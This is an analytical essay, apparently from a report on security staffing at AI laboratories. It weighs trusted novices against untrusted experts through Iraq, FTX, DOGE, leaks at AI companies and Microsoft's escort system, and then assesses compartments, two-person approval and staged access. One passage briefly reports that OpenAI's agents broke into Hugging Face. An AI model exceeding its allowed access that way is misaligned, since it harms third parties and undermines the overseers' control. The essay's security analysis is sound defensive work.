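The best-known hire was Jay Hallen, a 24-year-old who worked in real estate and had no background in finance. He took charge of reopening Baghdad's stock exchange. The Inspector General rated him qualified because he met four of the five requirements for a "privatization associate", but did not assess his work. Hallen wanted computerised trading and a new securities law. He got the law, but the Iraqi brokers reopened the exchange with whiteboards, and their chairman said they would have opened months earlier without him. Hallen is an odd example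 of hiring for loyalty, because he had mixed feelings about the war and was hired after sending his résumé to an official he had met while applying for a job at the White House.

The health ministry is a clearer case. Frederick Burkle, a doctor with four postgraduate degrees who had worked in Kosovo and Somalia, lost the job of rebuilding Iraq's health system a week after Baghdad fell. According to The Seattle Times, a senior official told him that the White House wanted a "loyalist". His replacement was James Haveman, a social worker whom Michigan's former Republican governor had recommended. Haveman had run Michigan's health department, so he had plenty of experience, but in a very different place. He spent almost all of the ministry's $793 million in American reconstruction money on maternity hospitals and local clinics, which left nothing for emergency rooms while insurgents were injuring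 large numbers of people. He also had experts shorten Iraq's list of approved medicines. When he left, 40% of the drugs the ministry considered essential were out of stock in its hospitals.

Haveman answered that a list of 4,500 drugs was too unwieldy to order and distribute. *A hit piece takes more hits* (2006), a post on the conservative blog Power Line, defended Haveman's record and accused Chandrasekaran of getting facts wrong about Simone Ledeen, another young hire, because he had not checked them with her. Chandrasekaran had described her as one of two inexperienced people who managed Iraq's $13 billion budget. Whatever her exact role, Rodney Bent, who took over the CPA's budget office in late 2003, said none of his staff had worked on a budget before coming to Iraq.

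### Would experts have done better in Iraq?

The CPA would have struggled with any staff. According to the United States Institute of Peace, looters had gutted 17 of Iraq's 23 ministries, and there was no backup plan. The CPA had about a third fewer people than it needed. Many signed up for only three months, and just seven people stayed from beginning to end. Bent's predecessor had asked for 31 people and had four when he left.

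Loyalty tests don't explain all the inexperience. Government Executive's *Reconstruction Zone* (2006) reports that federal agencies sent few volunteers when the CPA asked for them, so experts were already scarce when O'Beirne turned some away. The State Department took over after the CPA closed, and the Los Angeles Times' *Rapid Personnel Shifts Hinder U.S. Efforts to Rebuild Iraq* found that many posts then went to junior diplomats with no Arabic and no background in the region, because senior diplomats didn't want to face the danger.

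The best comparison is with the US Treasury's team in Iraq, which was well qualified and faced the same looting and violence. By early June 2003, more than 1.5 million Iraqi workers and pensioners were receiving regular payments. Over the following winter, the occupation replaced the country's currency through 243 banks, although insurgents attacked 15 of the convoys that delivered the notes. The team had some advantages, since it had planned the currency exchange before the war and could easily tell whether people had been paid. Still, its success is good evidence that the choice of staff mattered.

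### FTX: bad bookkeeping and theft

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, once the world's second-largest crypto exchange, with a few friends and colleagues. He, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh were effective altruists, and he had met his co-founder Gary Wang at a mathematics camp. Ellison ran Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also controlled. All four were 30 or younger when both firms collapsed in November 2022.

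They were clever, and Bankman-Fried and Ellison had traded for a leading Wall Street firm, but none of them had ever run a large financial company. John Ray, who took over as chief executive to manage the bankruptcy, had helped wind up the energy company Enron. In *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (2022), he told Congress that he had never seen "such an utter failure of corporate controls". He blamed the concentration of power in "a very small group of grossly inexperienced and unsophisticated individuals".

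His team's first report gives some idea of what he meant. *FTX execs 'joked internally' about losing track of millions in assets* (Daniel, 2023) reports that 56 companies in the group produced no financial statements. Staff asked for payments in a chat channel, and managers approved them with emoji, including transfers of tens of millions of dollars. Bankman-Fried wrote, "We sometimes find $50m of assets lying around that we lost track of". According to The Block, Alameda often had trouble working out what investments it held.

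Bankman-Fried admitted the poor controls but denied fraud (Fortune, 2022). A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence. An appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026 and described FTX as his "personal piggy bank", according to Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. He applied for a presidential pardon in the same week as the appeals ruling, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

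Inexperience can explain lost records, but not the theft. Someone had to write code into FTX's software that let Alameda run up a negative balance, gave it a $65 billion line of credit and exempted it from the rule that automatically closed other customers' losing positions. Ellison, Singh and Wang pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. FTX had a high chance of a serious mistake (e in the formula for expected loss), but the disaster came mainly from betrayal, the chance of which is p. A good accountant would have lowered e, but would have lowered p only with the power to block transfers. Ray found that senior managers could reach customers' assets and that no control stopped them from moving the money.

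The people at the top of FTX were not trustworthy, and their shared beliefs helped to hide it, so FTX is a poor example of trusted beginners making honest mistakes. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that colleagues had been calling Bankman-Fried unethical and duplicitous since 2018. Leaders of the effective altruism movement said he had deceived them too. One who later advised his charitable foundation said the complaints had made Bankman-Fried sound reckless and bad at managing people, but not like someone who might be committing fraud.

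Besides lowering people's guard, the beliefs may have made fraud easier to justify. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried considered himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts only by their results, and that he didn't accept the usual justifications for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". An interviewer who asked about his values could have concluded that he was deeply committed to doing good. But fraud was also common in crypto among people who didn't share this philosophy. Alex Mashinsky, who founded the crypto lender Celsius, was in his fifties and had no known ties to effective altruism. His company failed four months before FTX, and he was sentenced to 12 years in prison for fraud.

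### DOGE and the "munchable" contracts

President Trump created DOGE in January 2025 to cut federal spending, and Elon Musk led it in practice. Its public call for recruits, two months earlier, had sought both ability and shared beliefs, asking for "super high-IQ small-government revolutionaries" who would work more than 80 hours a week. Wired magazine soon identified six DOGE engineers aged between 19 and 24 with little or no experience of government. One of them, Luke Farritor, had won a prize for using AI to read a word inside a Roman scroll that Vesuvius had burnt. DOGE also recruited experienced executives, such as Tom Krause, the head of a large software company, who led its team at the Treasury.

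ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, described in June 2025 what happened when DOGE reviewed contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer who had founded a successful software company but never worked in health care or government, wrote a program that used AI to label contracts "munchable" if the department could supposedly do without them. It flagged more than 2,000. ProPublica obtained the code and found several faults:

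- The program gave the AI model only the first 10,000 characters or so of each contract, and so often left out most of the text.
- The model invented prices. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.
- The instructions asked whether the department's own staff could do the work, but gave the model no information about what those staff did.

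By then, the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. ProPublica could not determine how much the program had influenced each decision. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes, but said that people were supposed to check the list and that he would never advise anyone to simply follow his code's output. The department defended the review.

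Lavingia's mistakes look like those of a good programmer who doesn't know the field. Someone who had worked in federal purchasing would have known that the government publishes the value of its contracts, so an AI model didn't need to guess it. The deadline also contributed. The president had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and a team of veterans might also have cut corners to finish in that time.

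Treasury staff, not DOGE, made the clearest error at the department. Marko Elez, a 25-year-old engineer who had worked for Musk's companies, was supposed to have read-only access to the government's payment systems. A Treasury official told a court that on 5 February 2025 staff mistakenly gave him permission to alter one system's database. They noticed the next day and corrected it. Elez had used the system only while a Treasury employee supervised him, and officials found no sign that he had changed anything or even knew that he could.

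Treasury investigators later found that Elez had himself broken a rule by emailing a spreadsheet of people's names and payment details to two officials at another agency without encrypting it or getting approval. They rated the risk as low because the file contained no social security numbers or dates of birth. Judge Jeannette Vargas had blocked the DOGE team's access that February, partly because the Treasury had granted it so hastily. She began to restore access in April after the department showed that it had vetted and trained a new team member.

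A later, more serious disclosure concerns loyalty rather than skill. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected what it had told a court about DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration, which holds records on nearly every American. The staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server, and one had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The agency had found no evidence that the group received its data, but it still could not say exactly what was on the server.

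Musk defended DOGE by saying that it would make mistakes but fix them quickly. He told the cabinet in February 2025 that it had accidentally cancelled work on preventing Ebola and then restored it, although health workers disputed that all of the work had resumed. DOGE staff also helped to move the government's paper-based retirement applications online, which earlier officials had attempted for decades. Fixing mistakes afterwards is reasonable when building a website, but it works less well when a file has been leaked.

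### Two leaks at Anthropic in one week

Anthropic emphasizes hiring people who believe in its mission more than any other AI company does, and in the spring of 2026 it made two embarrassing mistakes within a week. On 26 March Fortune reported that nearly 3,000 unpublished files from the company's blog were accessible to anyone who knew how to look. They included a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. The publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Anthropic blamed human error and said the files were early drafts and did not involve its core systems or customer data.

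Five days later Anthropic released an update to its coding tool, Claude Code, and accidentally included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the tool's source code, about 500,000 lines. Copies spread within hours. The company again blamed human error and said the leak had exposed no customer data or passwords. Neither leak included model weights. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said somebody had missed a manual step in the release process, and that the process was at fault, not the person.

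Both mistakes resemble a server misconfiguration that could expose a model's weights, so they are a fair warning about the company's procedures. They are almost no evidence on whether hiring for mission leads to more errors, because other companies have leaks too. In 2023 the security firm Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including copies of two employees' computers, through a badly configured link. In 2025 Wiz found an open database at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that contained users' chats.

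Suppose two companies of the same size are equally careless, and two leaks happen between them. There is a 50% chance that both leaks will be at the same company. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only if the first six leaks are all at one company, which has a probability of about 3%.

A fair comparison would also count opportunities for error. If one company publishes 500 software updates a year and leaks something twice, its error rate is 0.4%. A company that publishes 50 and leaks once has a rate of 2%, five times as high, but would get half as many bad headlines. AI companies don't publish these figures, and mistakes in public software are much easier for outsiders to find than mistakes on a private server. There is also no reason to think beginners caused either leak. Anthropic pays enough to hire very good engineers, and it tests candidates' skills as well as giving them a culture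 interview.

### Who could have stopped them?

Iraq, FTX and DOGE had different kinds of people in charge, but in each case those who saw a problem lacked the power to stop it:

| Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Members of the CPA's police team, whose chief, Bernard Kerik, went on night raids and slept through the day | They considered reporting him but expected to be ignored |
| Brett Harrison, president of FTX's American arm, who complained about how the company was run | FTX cut his bonus and told him to apologise; he refused and resigned |
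| A lawyer at Alameda who raised concerns about weak controls | The firm dismissed the lawyer |
| David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, who resisted giving DOGE's allies access to payment systems | He left after more than 30 years in government |

The first row comes from The Seattle Times, and the two FTX rows come from Daniel. Kerik said he had done his best without enough money for foreign police advisers. FTX also paid more than $25 million to six whistleblowers, according to The Block's *FTX Group paid $25 million to settle whistleblowers' claims* (2024).

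FTX and the Treasury therefore already had people who understood the danger, and one more expert without authority would probably have changed little. Hiring for loyalty can make this worse, because people who share their leader's aims may be slower to suspect anything and quicker to treat an objection as disloyal. But a leader who wants no opposition can also sideline neutral experts, so weak controls may have caused much of the harm that people attribute to the hiring.

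### The committed teams that nobody writes about

These three cases are famous because they went wrong. If 100 committed young teams and 900 conventional ones start work, and a tenth of each kind fail disastrously, anyone who collects disasters by committed young teams will find ten. Those ten will look like a pattern, even though the other 90 avoided disaster and the conventional teams failed at the same rate.

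NASA's mission control is a good example of a team that succeeded. Steve Bales was 26 when he became responsible for the lunar lander's guidance computer during the Apollo 11 landing in July 1969. About two weeks earlier, his trainers had set off a computer alarm during a practice landing, and Bales had wrongly called off the landing. The flight director, Gene Kranz, then ordered the team to write down the right response to every possible alarm. Jack Garman, a 24-year-old engineer, kept the list. When a similar alarm sounded a few minutes before the real touchdown, Garman and Bales recognised within seconds that it was safe to continue.

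At 26, Bales had the authority to stop the landing, while FTX's lawyers had been given no comparable power. He had also made his mistake in a rehearsal, where it did no harm. NASA had no veteran to choose over him, since nobody had ever landed people on the Moon, but an AI company that needs someone to guard its servers can usually find people who have done that job elsewhere. Apollo 11 is also no more representative than FTX, because people remember it for having succeeded.

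## Designing jobs so that less trust is needed

An employer who can't find someone both trusted and expert can change the job instead. An expert whose loyalty is in doubt can do less harm with access to one research method than with access to all of them. A trusted beginner can do less harm if a colleague has to approve dangerous commands. These arrangements all take extra time, and each can fail.

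### Compartments for secrets that people remember

Research methods are harder to confine than model weights, because they also exist in documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat compartmentation as the main defence for methods and describe how it would tighten over five security levels. Their example is an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixes of data.

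| Level | What happens to Dr Chen's request |
|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read |
| 1 | She opens the other team's files herself, as any employee could |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| 3 | A member of the other team writes a summary that omits the techniques, and software logs the transfer |
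| 4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark |
| 5 | She doesn't know who is on the other team. A security officer reviews the summary, and it reaches her team on a removable drive under two people's control |

Level 2 seems to offer the best tradeoff. Dr Chen only needed the summary, so she loses perhaps a day, and a thief who takes over her account no longer gets the recipe. Level 5 is far harder on staff, who might have to live on site and give up some foreign travel. Few researchers with other job offers would accept that.

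Compartments work badly when people don't know what to ask. If the other team notices a fault in Dr Chen's data, she may never hear of it, because she wouldn't think to ask. AI tools can also undo the separation. A coding assistant that can read every project may reveal a restricted method to someone who isn't allowed to open the file, so it should have only the permissions of the person using it.

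A company doesn't need the same level of protection for everything. It could protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2, and leave unprotected any idea that competitors will probably discover within weeks.

### OpenAI's shared code store

OpenAI's shared code store lacked such divisions, so anyone who could open it could read about many unrelated projects. According to the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried in November 2026, the store's density and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. Staff had also kept much of their research documentation on GitHub and Slack, where some employees feared an intruder could find it.

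OpenAI says it keeps the model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

A shared code store is risky even if every employee is honest. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, reports that researchers from the security company Hacktron started with a bug in OpenAI's public forum and reached its internal code store in under 72 hours. They took over an employee's account and got in through that employee's coding agent. They read no source code and stopped after proposing one harmless change, but a criminal would presumably have gone further.

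A single store lets engineers fix a problem across several projects at once, and it makes coding agents more useful because they can see everything. A company can keep some of these benefits by letting people and agents read widely while strictly limiting what they can change. This guards against sabotage but not against the theft of training methods, which requires only read access.

### How much do compartments slow research?

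While OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that such rules made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said. The company later gave more people access to the specific information they needed.

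Constantin reports, citing the Financial Times, that by November 2026 OpenAI was using turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. That rule is sensible, since senior people don't necessarily need to know a project's secrets. But turnstiles do little to protect a project if staff outside the closed area can read its code from their own desks.

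Nobody seems to have measured the slowdown. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strict measures greatly reduce productivity, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Leo Szilard, a critic of compartmentation, claimed that it delayed the atomic bomb by eighteen months, but this was a guess.

The delay caused by compartments probably depends on how the work is organised. Suppose a three-month project needs five answers from other teams, and each takes two working days to approve. If the researchers can ask all five questions at the start, they lose two days. If each answer determines the next question, they lose two weeks, about 15% of the project. Compartments would therefore probably slow exploratory research more than routine engineering. An AI company could check this by recording how long each request waits for approval and what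 the researcher does in the meantime.

### Two-person approval

Some actions are dangerous enough that no one should be able to take them alone. Suppose 100 engineers can copy the model weights, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is 9.5%. If every copy needs a second engineer's approval, a theft normally takes two willing engineers, and the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.5%. They would also have to find each other, which is harder if software picks the approver at random.

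Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend something similar for the most sensitive research methods, but only from level 4 upwards.

Two-person approval takes up skilled people's time. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, 20 requests a week take five hours, and 200 take 50 hours, which is more than a full-time job. By then the approvers are probably clicking "yes" without reading. Two-person approval is therefore better kept for a short list of actions, such as copying weights, changing who can access them and switching off the logs.

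Two-person approval also catches honest mistakes, unless both people misunderstand the system in the same way. It offers less protection against coercion, as the Belfast bank robbery showed.

### Access that expires

Time-limited access lets an engineer use a sensitive server on request, for a particular task, and ends when the time is up. If the engineer needs the server for two hours a week, a stolen password would work for only about 1% of the week. However, engineers have to make more requests, and the company needs an emergency route in case a server fails at night when nobody is awake to approve access.

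Time limits don't stop authorised people from stealing files while they have access. Logs may deter theft, or at least identify the thief later, but only if someone reads them. Google's logs recorded a year of Linwei Ding's uploads before anyone checked them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest compulsory holidays and job rotation, which banks have long used against fraud. A stand-in may notice odd transfers that the usual person has been explaining away. But the stand-in has to know the system well enough to recognize them as odd, and a small team may have nobody else who does.

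### Staged access for new staff

A company can give newcomers more access as they prove themselves. A new engineer might spend three months proposing changes to test servers, then make those changes alone, and only later propose changes to the servers that hold the weights.

Staged access is a good way to test skill. Suppose the company promotes anyone who makes 50 proposals in a row without a serious fault. An engineer who gets 1% of proposals seriously wrong has a 61% chance of passing at the first attempt, while one who gets 6% wrong has only a 5% chance. The record shows much less about loyalty, because a patient spy would do careful work too. Ding behaved well, as far as anyone knows, for about three years before he began copying files. Staged access still delays a planted spy and limits what people who leave early can take.

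Starting new hires on the test servers for six months is a nuisance for experienced people. A specialist recruited to fix an urgent security problem can't wait that long, so the company might instead give them early access under close supervision.

Companies also have to take access away when a job changes. Otherwise, long-serving staff collect permissions from every job they have held, and the compartments gradually merge.

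### Outside advisers on narrow questions

An expert whom a company doesn't trust with the whole project may still be able to answer one question about it. A cryptographer can judge whether an encryption design is sound without knowing what it protects.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. It said the two groups would publish the terms and scope of their work, which lets outsiders see what they were and weren't asked to do. In November OpenAI also invited researchers from the security company Cathedral to work with its own teams and models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Cathedral's role sounds wider, so it probably requires more trust.

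Someone inside the company must already understand the problem fairly well to write a good question. A company that asks whether its encryption is sound may get a correct "yes" even though the real weakness is a forgotten copy of the files. A company can also choose a question whose answer it will like. And if the limits are vague, staff won't know what they may tell the adviser. That uncertainty was part of the dispute over the dismissed researcher who dealt with METR.

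### Microsoft's digital escorts

Another arrangement pairs an expert with a trusted colleague who watches the work. Microsoft did this for almost a decade on US Defense Department computer systems, as ProPublica revealed in July 2025.

The department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft wanted its cloud computing business but relied on engineers in China, India and Europe. Officials suggested hiring Americans to maintain the systems. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, said this would have cost too much and called supervision by "escorts" the "path of least resistance".

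When a system needed work, an engineer in China took on the job, and an American escort with a security clearance joined a video call. The engineer briefly described the task and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. The data were not classified, but some directly supported military operations.

The escorts often could not judge what they were pasting. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised the job in January 2025 at $18 an hour. The job required a Secret clearance, but particular technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". An escort there said that people got the job "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers". The contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who helped to build the system, said that if someone ran a harmful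 program under an innocent name, the escorts "would have no idea". He thought such a person could do only limited damage, and that escorting at least provided "a recording and a witness".

Several people had warned Microsoft. A former employee who worked on security strategy opposed the escort arrangement before it began, and a project manager who helped hire the first escorts doubted that the low pay would attract people with the "right eyes". The Insight Global escort repeatedly raised the skills gap over several years. In 2024 a former contractor, Tom Schiller, complained to a Defense Department hotline, but an inspector general closed the case and referred it to management.

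Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that escorts received training in protecting data and preventing harm. It also pointed to automated code checks and an internal review called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States considers whether a request is safe. Insight Global said it assessed applicants' technical skills. These safeguards may have stopped some bad commands, but outsiders can't tell how many because Microsoft wouldn't explain how Lockbox worked.

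Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts. In the security plan it submitted in February 2025, which ProPublica obtained, the company wrote that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel", but didn't mention that some of those people were foreigners working in China. Microsoft chose and paid Kratos, the outside firm that assessed its security, as the government's process allows. Kratos strongly denied that this affected its judgement.

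Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud systems in July 2025. ProPublica reported that in August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had tampered with any code. According to ProPublica, new rules issued in September ban staff based in China, require logs that identify both the escort and the engineer, and require escorts to be "technically qualified" in the system concerned. A law signed in December bars people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the department's cloud systems. The Pentagon did not tell ProPublica that month the status of the investigation or the audit.

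No attack by an escorted engineer is publicly known, though escorts who couldn't understand the commands might not have noticed one.

### How much a supervisor needs to know

Federal guidelines for maintenance work in restricted offices already said that escorts should be both cleared and "technically qualified". Microsoft's system kept the clearance requirement but largely dropped the one for technical qualification.

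The specialist and the trusted novice from the earlier example show why that matters. The specialist has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year and the novice 0.2%. Suppose the novice now supervises the specialist and enters the commands:

| Share of malicious commands the novice recognises | Chance of a breach by either |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 1.15% |
| 20% | About 1% |
| 80% | About 0.4% |

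Adding a novice who recognises only 5% of malicious commands makes the company slightly less safe than if the specialist worked alone, because a second person now has access. The figures don't account for the possibility that a witness and a recording may deter some people, though an expert who knows that the witness can't follow the work has less to fear.

A trusted supervisor therefore needs enough skill to recognise a bad instruction. This takes less skill than writing a good one, and people can learn it faster if they supervise only one system. The Insight Global escort said that the tasks varied too widely for anyone to learn them all. Microsoft's escorts had the authority to end a suspicious session, but they often couldn't tell when something was wrong. At FTX, some people saw problems but couldn't stop them.

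Better escorts cost more than $18 an hour, which reduces the saving that made the system attractive. An employer can test whether they are worth the extra money by occasionally sending them a harmless command that they should refuse and counting how many refuse it.

### An illustration with five roles

The same example, with invented figures throughout, can show which jobs in an AI laboratory most need trust, skill or both. As in the earlier comparison, the novice's extra trustworthiness is worth 0.008D a year and the specialist's extra skill is worth 0.04L a year, where D is the damage from a breach and L is the damage from a mistake. Better work adds another $6 million in the researcher's job and $1 million in the outside adviser's.

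The damage figures, in millions of dollars, assume that the safeguard in the second column is already in place:

| Role | Safeguard | D | L | Extra trust is worth | Extra skill is worth | Needs most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who runs the weights servers | A second engineer approves every copy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 40 | Both |
| Safety tester | Logged access to one model at a time | 500 | 200 | 4 | 8 | Both |
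| Training researcher | Sees one secret method in ten | 50 | 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | Skill |
| Outside chip specialist | Gets a written question and no access | 5 | 5 | 0.04 | 1.2 | Skill |
| Coordinator who knows who works on what | Sees no technical files | 500 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | Trust |

Compartments reduce the need for trust, as the researcher's row shows. If the researcher could see all ten methods, D would be 500 and extra trust would be worth $4 million a year, as much as for the tester. Because the researcher can see only one, the laboratory can hire the best researcher available and worry much less about loyalty.

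The coordinator's job suits a committed person who is not yet an expert. That person needs to be discreet, because a foreign intelligence service could use a list of who holds which secret to decide whom to approach.

The laboratory should look hard for someone both trusted and expert to work on the weights servers. If it has to choose, the specialist is the better choice on these figures, paired with a trusted colleague who knows enough about servers to refuse a bad command. A committed novice could learn the job by proposing changes for the two of them to check.
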